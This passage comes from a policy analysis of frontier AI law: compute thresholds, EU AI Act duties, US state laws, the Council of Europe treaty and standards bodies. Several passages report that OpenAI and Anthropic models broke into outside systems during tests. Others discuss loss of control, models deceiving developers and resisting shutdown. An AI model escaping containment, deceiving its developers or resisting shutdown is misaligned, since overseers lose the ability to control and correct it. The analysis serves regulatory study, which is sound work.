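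The $1 billion test covers a rich start-up with no sales better than a revenue test does, because it counts what the company spends. It still doesn't cover a small company with a dangerous model, and DeepSeek's low training compute suggests that such a company isn't a remote possibility. The sample wording also counts spending only if the work aims at abilities comparable to or beyond those of typical human thought, so a company that wanted to stay under the limit could describe much of its research as less ambitious. Goemans and colleagues add that supervising developers does little about open-weight models once others are running them, and that it can turn into form-filling.

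Ball and Ramakrishnan also allow for a mixture, in which a model's properties trigger the law but the duties cover the company's wider activities. SB 53, which California enacted two months after their paper, partly works this way. It uses compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to identify the large ones, and some of its rules, such as protection for employees who report dangers, concern the company more than the model. Such a law still has the weaknesses of a compute threshold when determining which companies it covers, but a company that is already covered gains less by keeping a particular model just under 10^26.

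### A definition without a number

World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from November, sets no threshold. It comes from the AI committee of a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of a yearly internet conference in Wuzhen, China. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese universities, Zeng's institute and the conference's staff. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed, as did several foreign bodies, including the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a French safety group. The report states that it doesn't represent the position of any country or institution, so it is not an official Chinese definition.

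It defines frontier AI as models "at the frontier of capability in general-purpose or specialized domains", together with the agents, groups of agents and robots built on them. It sets no fixed limit for parameters or training compute. What counts as frontier AI changes with the technology and depends on a system's tools, permissions and surroundings. The definition therefore covers most of what Goemans and colleagues say a compute threshold misses. A modest model with excellent tools could qualify, and a narrow model could too, as it could under the definition used at Bletchley.

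This is a sensible choice for a report that surveys risks, because a company it misclassifies faces no consequences. In law, it would bring back the uncertainty that numerical thresholds removed. A developer would have to know where the frontier stood in every specialised field, and a model could enter or leave the category because a customer had given it access to a new tool. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference report does recommend testing models before deployment against capability thresholds set in advance. A government that adopted this recommendation would still have to decide which developers must run the tests.

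## What covered developers must do

A company whose model crosses one of these thresholds mostly has to document the model, test it and report what goes wrong. Neither the EU nor California requires it to get a licence first, the strictest measure that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023. The laws differ more in who sees the results and what that body can do about them.

### Two sets of duties in Europe

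The EU AI Act places one set of duties on developers of all general-purpose models and a second set on developers whose models carry systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 53* contains the first set, as amended in July 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* contains the second.

| Subject | Every general-purpose model | Added for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Record how the developer trained and tested the model, with the results, for regulators who ask | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave |
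| Risk | Explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it | Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level |
| Incidents | No duty | Keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" |
| Security | No duty | Protect the model and the hardware it runs on |
| Training data | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data | Nothing further |
| Open-source release | Exempt from the documentation duties | No exemption |

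The first set of duties mostly requires developers to pass on information. In the earlier hiring example, the company that sold the tool had a legal duty to deal with bias but knew little about the model inside it. The model's developer must now give such a company enough information to understand the model and meet its own obligations.

The open-source exemption weakens this. A developer qualifies by releasing the model under a free licence and publishing its weights, its architecture and information on its use. Anyone can then examine the model, but they can't tell from the weights which tests the developer ran or what it found. A small firm building on such a model may have to repeat those tests.

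### The Code of Practice and its four risks

Article 55 is short, and phrases such as "an adequate level" of cybersecurity give engineers little guidance. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for developers of all general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to the Commission.

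That chapter concentrates on four risks, which Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The procedure is much like the one companies promised in Seoul, in which a developer decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and stops if safeguards can't keep a model within that limit. But signatories now have to send their reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

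One of the tests measures human uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Critics of separate rules had asked for this marginal-risk comparison. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found it in only two documents, the EU's Code and a British government paper on testing.

The Code also gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Article 55 itself sets no fixed period, and Schwab and colleagues argue that a company can never breach a duty that has no deadline. That slightly overstates the problem, since a court could find that a year's silence was undue delay, but a fixed deadline is much easier to enforce.

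Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but doesn't guarantee that the Commission will find the company compliant. Only a harmonised European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU.

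### The rules on models came first

The Commission's 2021 draft had no article on general-purpose AI, but the duties on these models have applied since August 2025, well before most of the rules that were in the draft. The Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties on high-risk uses. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of general-purpose models will therefore have had legal duties for 28 months before the high-risk duties apply to companies that sell hiring tools.

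Critics who worry that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms could fairly cite this timetable, since a job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects in 2027 will have less protection than the 2021 draft promised. But the delay is weak evidence about lawmakers' motives, because a main reason for it was that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The same amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

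### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model developers. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model or have independent experts do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to the Act's preamble on SpringLex.

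*Article 101* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, that is €600 million. In *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026), Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, said he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

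The AI Office took the first step in late August, when it sent formal questions to developers. More than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data had to provide them and describe how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A separate set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes the Commission's approach before August as very cooperative.

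In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among those questioned, dpa reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. They had told the Commission before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

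By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

A case would raise the question of whether the Act applies to a model before its release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, and Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to do so. If the Commission decides that the Act doesn't cover unreleased models, much of the danger that Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate from training onwards would fall outside the rules until a company released the model.

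Another weakness is that the Commission relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and several supporters asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, a company that tested carelessly could submit much the same paperwork as a careful one.

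### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws target rarer and larger disasters. Maldonado explains that they define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. California's SB 53 sets the casualty threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident, and includes only certain causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control.

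A large developer in California must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does if so. The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model. This turns the Seoul promise into law, because a company that ignores its own framework can now face a penalty. But the company still writes the framework, and the state cannot reject a weak one. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty to publish. Illinois's SB 315 uses California's definition of a frontier model, so companies don't have to apply a third definition.

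California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. That is shorter than California's usual deadline, but the 72 hours start later if the developer investigates slowly.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act has a general duty to report near misses, according to research that Schwab and colleagues cite. California makes a partial exception when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, outside a test designed to provoke deception. The developer must report this even if nobody has been hurt.

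California also forbids developers from punishing employees responsible for managing these risks for reporting a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In Europe, the AI Office runs an anonymous channel that contractors can use too. Such reports could be a useful check on what companies disclose, since an engineer may know about a failed test that isn't in the published report.

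SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A large developer must publish the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model, so it could comply by stating that none did. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. New York can impose $3 million for repeated violations. Bad publicity is probably a greater deterrent than fines for these companies.

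In September 2026, the lawmakers behind all three laws called on developers to go further. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked developers to agree among themselves on a pace of development that outsiders could verify. They wrote that technical progress was likely to move faster than government action.

### The voluntary federal scheme

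The federal scheme gives the government access to the model, which California doesn't ask for. Under President Trump's order of June 2026, companies can let federal agencies examine a covered model for up to 30 days before its wider release, Tom's Hardware reports. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The developer may also work with the government to choose trusted partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). This early access is close to the head start for defenders that even Kapoor and Narayanan thought worthwhile.

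A company can decline to take part, and the public may never learn what the testers found. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either, and they did not cover every frontier developer.

The Associated Press reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its auditing terms go further than California law, but the accord has no legal force.

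The US government can use stronger powers. Its June directive on two of Anthropic's models was aimed only at foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out of the models for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. No European regulator has taken comparable action under the AI Act. But the Act sets out in advance what developers must do and how those duties will be enforced, whereas the American directive left unclear what evidence the government had and how anyone could review it.

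### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments have to deal with frontier models that companies train abroad. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, the UK, India, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea. They counted France and Germany separately, although EU law applies in both. Five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026 and found 101 relevant documents. They recorded each provision in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing. Outside experts checked the findings.

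Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven had provisions in all four. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Six of the 136 provisions on evaluation were binding, and most of the 136 let organisations assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions had a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office had the power to act on its findings.

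At most two jurisdictions, the EU and South Korea, legally require developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU does so, but their detailed findings include South Korea, whose law also uses a compute threshold. Only the EU has a channel for reporting serious incidents, since South Korea's AI law doesn't provide one. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would require evaluations, but none had passed.

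The paper is a draft, and its sample is not representative of the world. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that building their categories partly from the EU Act helps the EU score well. Counting legal force can also understate what a rule achieves. For example, a Japanese expert told them that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

The other governments may still get some benefit from EU law. A developer that makes a model safer for European customers will often sell the same model elsewhere, because maintaining a separate version costs money. But a company can easily send documents and incident reports only to the EU, so Kenya's government, for example, might get the safer model but never learn what had gone wrong with it.

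### A hiring tool built on a frontier model

Suppose an American company trains a frontier model, a software firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a Spanish supermarket chain buys the tool. As in the earlier example, the model tends to underrate people who aren't writing in their first language.

| Company | Duties now | Added from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary, plus testing, security and incident reports for systemic risk | None |
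| Software firm | No high-risk duties | Risk management, technical documentation, checks before sale and incident reports |
| Supermarket | Ordinary equality and data-protection law | Follow the instructions, have a trained person oversee the tool, keep its logs, and tell staff and applicants about it |

Some employers will also have to assess the tool's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it, and send the results to a regulator. This duty falls mainly on public bodies and private firms that provide public services, so it would cover a public hospital but probably not the supermarket.

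None of these duties clearly requires the developer to correct the bias. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, but the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Smaller models also misjudge non-native writing, so the developer could argue that this bias doesn't qualify. The developer would have to give the software firm a good understanding of the model's limitations, but that helps only if the developer has looked for the bias.

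The United States has a similar gap. Hiring discrimination falls far short of a catastrophe as the state laws define it, so Maldonado points to separate rules on how people use AI, such as those in California, Colorado and Illinois. She thinks the two kinds of law should stay separate so that frontier rules can focus on exceptional dangers. That is sensible if the rules on use are secure, but the law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit against Colorado's.

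In Europe, the AI Office oversees the model and national authorities oversee the hiring tool. If the same company made both, the AI Office usually oversees both. The software firm can complain to the Commission if it suspects the developer has broken the rules on models. A rejected applicant can't report this through the AI Office's public complaints tool, which excludes breaches of those rules, as Help Net Security explains.

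The fault is also hard for any one company to detect. Suppose 300 employers use tools built on this model, and each wrongly turns down a few people a month. An employer might attribute its own cases to chance, and a software firm sees only its own customers' results. According to the research Schwab and colleagues cite, neither California's law nor the EU's has a way to add up related incidents that are too small to report individually. Dozens of employers could reject the same applicant because of this fault without any of them having an incident to report.

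## The Council of Europe treaty and the technical standards

The special duties for frontier developers come mainly from the EU and a few American states. The Council of Europe's AI treaty could bind many more countries, and companies around the world use technical standards written by committees. Both the treaty and the standards deal mostly with AI in general and so far add little for frontier models. The treaty's drafters focused on how AI affects people, regardless of the model's capability. The standards committees would need agreed methods for testing frontier models, which researchers are still developing.

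### Duties to protect rights, democracy and the rule of law

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries. It is separate from the EU, although every EU country belongs to it. Its members began to study the idea of an AI treaty in 2019 and set up a committee in 2022 to negotiate one. The Council of Europe describes the result as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It is a framework convention, so it sets general duties and leaves the details to national law or later agreements.

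The text, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature on 5 September 2024, places its duties on governments. Each party must have laws or other measures to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights. It must also try to stop people from using AI to undermine democratic institutions or the independence of judges, and to protect the public's ability to form opinions freely. Seven principles fill this out:

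- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- reliability
- safe innovation

Some of these provisions are stricter than others. A party must have measures to ensure accountability for harm, but it need only promote reliability "as appropriate", and the treaty only calls on it to allow supervised environments for testing new systems. The wording is weakest on reliability and testing, the subjects that are closest to the frontier debate and would matter most for frontier models.

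The treaty's most concrete duties help people challenge decisions. Suppose a public agency in Norway uses the hiring tool from the earlier example to fill a post, and the tool ranks an applicant too low because she writes in her second language. If the treaty were in force for Norway, the government would have to make sure that she could get enough information to contest the decision and could complain to a competent authority. She would still depend on Norwegian law for any claim against the agency or the vendor.

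Each party must also set up independent oversight and report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. The conference can discuss problems and recommend how to interpret the treaty. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty sets no fines and gives no international body the power to inspect a model.

### Companies, security agencies and laboratories

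A party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks those companies create. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists three declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to private companies. Ukraine will take other measures, which it doesn't specify. The EU will apply the obligations through the AI Act, as the European Commission (2025) had proposed.

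Nearly all frontier developers are private companies, so this choice largely determines what the treaty can do about them. In the EU, a developer that complies with the AI Act should have to do little or nothing more. The treaty mainly affects lawmakers there, who may rewrite the AI Act but can't stop addressing the risks from private AI altogether unless the EU breaks the treaty or leaves it. A country without such a law could promise other measures and then argue that voluntary agreements with its developers are enough. The other parties could question this in the conference but couldn't overrule it.

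Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that the treaty's lack of clarity about companies makes the law less predictable and jeopardises the treaty's purpose. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, called on member states to recognise, when ratifying the treaty, that it applies fully to private companies. The assembly also accepted that the provisions were general and abstract because the drafters had to accommodate different legal and political traditions. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also attributes the treatment of companies to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty. A stricter text would have protected people better in the countries that accepted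 it, but fewer countries would probably have done so.

The treaty excludes national defence altogether. A party also doesn't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. Because of that condition, Opinio Juris goes a little too far in calling this a blanket exemption, but the treaty gives nobody the job of checking whether a security agency meets the condition. Opinio Juris also notes that, according to the treaty's explanatory report, the exemption doesn't depend on who carries out the activity, so it could cover a developer working for an intelligence service. The secret American tests of how well models can hack would be easy to place under the exemption.

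The treaty also excludes research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test on an isolated computer would therefore be excluded, but the treaty would probably cover a test in which a model gets onto the internet and copies strangers' private messages, because that could interfere with their right to privacy. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 happened during tests, so this exception matters more in practice than it may have seemed to in 2024. The treaty is clearer on this point than the EU AI Act, whose application to unreleased models is still in dispute, but the treaty obliges only governments to respond.

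### How parties assess risk

Article 16 requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of a system's context and intended use, and of how severe and likely the harm is. They must continue throughout the system's life, include monitoring and written records, and, where appropriate, require tests before anyone first uses a system and after significant changes to it.

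The Council has published a method for doing this, called HUDERIA. The treaty doesn't mention it and no party has to use it. An organisation first looks at what the system is for, where people will use it and how its makers designed it, then decides whether the risks justify a fuller assessment. It consults the people the system may affect. It then rates each possible harm by how serious it would be, how many people it would affect, whether it could be reversed and how likely it is. Finally, it plans how to avoid or reduce the harm and what remedy to offer, and repeats the exercise as the system changes. Ukraine's digital ministry intends to introduce the method, according to The Gaze's *Ukraine Signs Council of Europe’s Groundbreaking AI Convention*.

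This works well for the hiring tool. The context is recruitment, the people to consult include second-language speakers, and an employer can estimate the number of wrongful rejections from a sample and reverse them. A frontier model causes the same difficulty here as it did for the Commission's risk tiers, because its customers haven't chosen a context yet and nobody can say how likely it is to help someone make a biological weapon, even though the assessor would know how grave that harm would be.

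### What the treaty could reach without a frontier class

The treaty's drafters had no need for a frontier class because they graded risks by their effect on people. If a crude scoring program and a leading language model each wrongly deny a family its benefits, the violation is the same. The Council of Europe calls the treaty "essentially technology-neutral" and says this is meant to help it last. This approach avoids the problem of compute thresholds going out of date. But the drafters also gave up the use of a threshold to pick out a few developers for closer attention before their models have affected anybody.

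The general duties could still apply to much of what worries governments about frontier models. Article 16 covers potential as well as actual effects, and an attack with a biological weapon would affect the right to life. A party could rely on this to require tests for dangerous capabilities before release. Large-scale manipulation, one of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, would come under the duty to protect people's ability to form opinions. Loss of control fits less naturally, because a model that resisted being switched off would matter under the treaty only for what it might then do to people or institutions.

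A party must also consider whether to ban or suspend AI uses that it thinks are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This duty covers only uses, so it doesn't extend to a model that is dangerous however its customers intend to use it. But the treaty expressly allows parties to protect people more widely than it requires, so a country could license frontier developers without breaching it.

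Parties must exchange information, as appropriate, about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that arise in research or in the private sector. The exclusion for research doesn't limit this duty. A government that learned of a dangerous result in a developer's laboratory would therefore have a reason under the treaty to tell the other parties, although "as appropriate" gives it wide discretion not to.

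The parties could also add a frontier class later. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and the Conference of the Parties can consider them. The Council has often extended its treaties with such instruments, including those on terrorism and data protection. An amendment to the AI treaty takes effect only once every party has accepted it, whereas a separate protocol could bind only the countries that wanted it. A protocol would be an easier starting point than a new treaty, provided the countries with frontier developers took part.

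### Two of five ratifications

The treaty isn't in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's governments approved it in April 2026 in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe, which had listed no further ratifications by 9 November.

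The treaty therefore needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the following month. If the fifth came on 10 January 2027, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

Far more countries negotiated the treaty than have signed it, so reports of broad support can mislead. All 46 member states took part in the drafting, as did ten other countries, the Holy See and the EU. When Albania signed on 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories, made up of 15 member states, the EU and five non-member countries (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). No EU country has signed separately, so the ratifications still needed will most likely come from non-EU members such as Norway, Switzerland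 or the UK.

The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, but signing doesn't make it a party, and ratification looks unlikely while President Trump opposes binding rules on AI. China didn't take part in the drafting and could join only after the treaty enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every party. For now, the treaty binds neither of the countries where most frontier developers are based, and in the EU it relies on a law that already covers those developers.

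### Who writes the standards

A party that takes the treaty's reliability principle seriously must still decide what "adequate quality and security" means for a particular system. Governments usually leave such questions to standards bodies, and five of these bodies matter most for AI.

| Body | Who takes part | AI work |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, which send experts | Vocabulary, risk management, management systems |
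| JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies from the EU and its neighbours | Standards the Commission requested for the AI Act |
| ITU | Governments, with companies and universities | Networks, media, agents |
| IEEE | Engineers and companies | Ethics in design, transparency, bias |
| NIST | US government staff, with public comment | Risk framework and guidance on generative AI |

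ISO is the world's general standards organisation, and IEC is its counterpart for electrical technology. CEN and CENELEC are their European equivalents, and IEEE is an international association of engineers based in the United States. Both Chinese and American experts sit on SC 42, so in this respect the committee is more inclusive than the treaty.

An ISO or IEC standard starts as a member's proposal and goes through several drafts, often over about three years. To pass the main vote, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. The organisations aim for consensus, meaning that no important party keeps objecting on a substantial point. A determined minority can therefore delay a text considerably.

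### How a voluntary standard gains legal effect

Large customers often put ISO standards in their contracts, and the rules of the World Trade Organization encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards. The EU goes further, in five steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular requirements of a law.
2. Experts draft them, and the national standards bodies comment and vote.
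3. The Commission checks whether the result fits the law.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, authorities must presume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

The result is called a harmonised standard. A company can ignore it and prove compliance some other way, and an authority can still show that a company broke the law despite following it. Most companies prefer to follow the standard and be presumed compliant, because they then don't have to argue about what a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" means. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In 2024, in a case about toy safety, it found an overriding public interest in free public access to such standards.

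In May 2023 the Commission requested AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, with a deadline of the end of April 2025. JTC 21 missed the deadline, which was a main reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems. The request covered high-risk systems but not general-purpose models, although the AI Act allows harmonised standards for both.

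### Managing a company and testing a model

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known AI standard, and companies can have an outside auditor certify that they meet it. It is a management-system standard, like those for quality or information security. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, check its own work and correct problems. The same requirements apply to a frontier developer and to a bank that buys a chatbot.

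A capability test examines a model. Testers might ask it to find the mistake in a failed virus experiment, then compare its answers with those of experts. Or they might give it access to a copy of a company's network and see whether it can break in. The result describes that model with the tools it had on the day of the test.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer to have a procedure for assessing risk, follow it and keep records, but it sets no minimum test and no score at which the developer must hold a model back. Two companies that make chemistry assistants could therefore both be certified, even if one spent months trying to get instructions for a nerve agent out of its model and the other asked its model 20 questions and concluded that the risk was low. A good auditor might doubt the second company's procedure, but the standard gives no threshold to judge it against. Anthropic obtained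 a certificate in January 2025, the year before it disclosed the break-ins by its models. This doesn't show that the auditor made a mistake, because certification doesn't assess what a company's models can do.

A test, in turn, can't show whether the company will act on a bad result, protect the model from theft or repeat the test after an update. A management system is meant to ensure these things. A useful frontier standard would have to name the tests and oblige the company to act on the results.

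The two traditions also define "risk" differently. ISO's general guidance on risk management, which ISO/IEC 23894 adapts to AI, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A vendor using the ISO definition could reasonably treat a discrimination lawsuit as the risk and the discrimination as its cause, but the EU wants the discrimination itself treated as the risk. ISO/IEC 42001 partly corrects for this by covering effects on individuals and society. JTC 21 still decided to write a separate European quality management standard for the AI Act, and a draft went out for public comment in October 2025.

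### What exists for general-purpose models

The most detailed guidance comes from outside the formal committees. Barrett and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a risk-management profile specifically for developers of general-purpose models. They ask developers to set limits on unacceptable risk in advance, look for foreseeable misuse, and have teams attack the model to find its weaknesses. They also ask developers to track important risks even if they can't yet be measured, and to review all of this before deciding whether to go ahead. The group can revise the profile whenever it likes because national delegations don't vote on it. For the same reason, the profile is voluntary and following it creates no legal presumption of compliance.

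NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 as a companion to its general risk framework. The profile lists 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons. NIST also drafted guidance on preventing the misuse of the most capable models, including how to estimate a model's dangerous abilities before training it. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but courts and legislators sometimes treat it as a sign of what a careful company would do.

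The ITU's work in 2026 included AI agents. As a telecoms body, it is well placed to help standardize how agents identify themselves to other software. When an agent books a flight or moves money, the software at the other end must be able to detect that it is dealing with an agent and identify whom the agent is acting for. Common formats for this information would be useful for agents of any size and would help investigators trace an agent that did harm, but they wouldn't show whether the underlying model could plan a cyberattack.

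The most useful documents on frontier risk therefore have the least legal force, and the European standards that will have legal force were commissioned for hiring tools and medical devices.

### Why standards for frontier models lag

The obvious reason is that drafting takes three years, during which developers replace their leading models several times. Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice in about ten months, partly because they didn't need votes from national delegations.

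But faster voting wouldn't be enough. Standards committees usually write down methods that many companies already use and that give the same result whoever applies them, such as tests of steel's strength. Two teams testing the same AI model can still get different results. Committees also have few frontier developers to learn from, and some of what those developers know is secret. Standards are public, so if one included a test of hacking skill, developers could train their models on the answers and attackers could use the hardest parts as a manual. A committee can avoid this by standardising how to design and report a test while a government institute keeps the questions secret.

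Defenders of slow consensus make a good argument that if a committee had fixed a test for dangerous capabilities in 2023, companies might still be passing it long after it had stopped being a useful measure, and the presumption of compliance would protect them. Slow agreement also means that more countries use the result. Critics reply that without an imperfect standard there is often no standard at all, and each developer chooses its own tests. Some rules could be agreed now, while the science is still changing, such as what a test report must disclose about the tools and the number of attempts a model had. It seems sensible to start with these and leave the tests themselves to documents that experts can revise every few months.

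Companies also have much influence over the committees. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the members of JTC 21 came from companies or consultancies. Employers pay for these experts' time and travel, while a charity or small firm may struggle to send anyone to years of meetings. Companies can argue that their engineers know what is feasible, and that a standard written without them would probably fail in use. This dilemma is worse for frontier models because most of the people who know how to run the hardest tests work for the few developers that would have to pass them. Paying independent testers to attend would help, and government institutes already employ some.

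### Whether human rights belong in standards

The EU AI Act exists partly to protect fundamental rights, and its harmonised standards are supposed to show companies how to comply. If the standards omitted rights, a robust and well-documented system could be presumed to comply with the Act even if it was unfair. Engineers also can't separate rights from technical decisions. For example, whoever decides how to measure a hiring tool's accuracy also decides whether to measure it separately for second-language speakers, and an average could hide the harm to them.

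The case against writing human rights into technical standards is that rights have to be weighed against each other and against other interests, which is work for courts and elected legislatures. A standards committee can agree on the breaking strength of a cable, but it can't use technical expertise to decide how much discrimination is acceptable. A company might also come to treat respect for rights as paperwork, and use that paperwork against an applicant who complains. In December 2025 ISO, IEC and the ITU promised in a joint statement in Seoul to pay more attention to human rights in their AI standards, so they now regard the subject as partly their responsibility.

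Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different decisions. A standard can specify how to compare the rejection rates of two groups, how large a sample to use and what to publish, but a law or a court has to decide what difference is unlawful. The same division would work for frontier models. A committee could standardise how to measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous experiment, and leave governments to decide how much help is too much.

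## What tests and incidents show about the argument

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote mostly about models that did not yet exist. Developers have since built several more generations, and the results bear on four of the paper's factual premises: that such models add severe danger, that nobody can reliably foresee it, that developers cannot prevent misuse, and that capabilities spread quickly. The evidence is far better for hacking than for biological weapons, because testers can run attacks on a simulated network without endangering anyone.

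### Severity: attacks on computer networks

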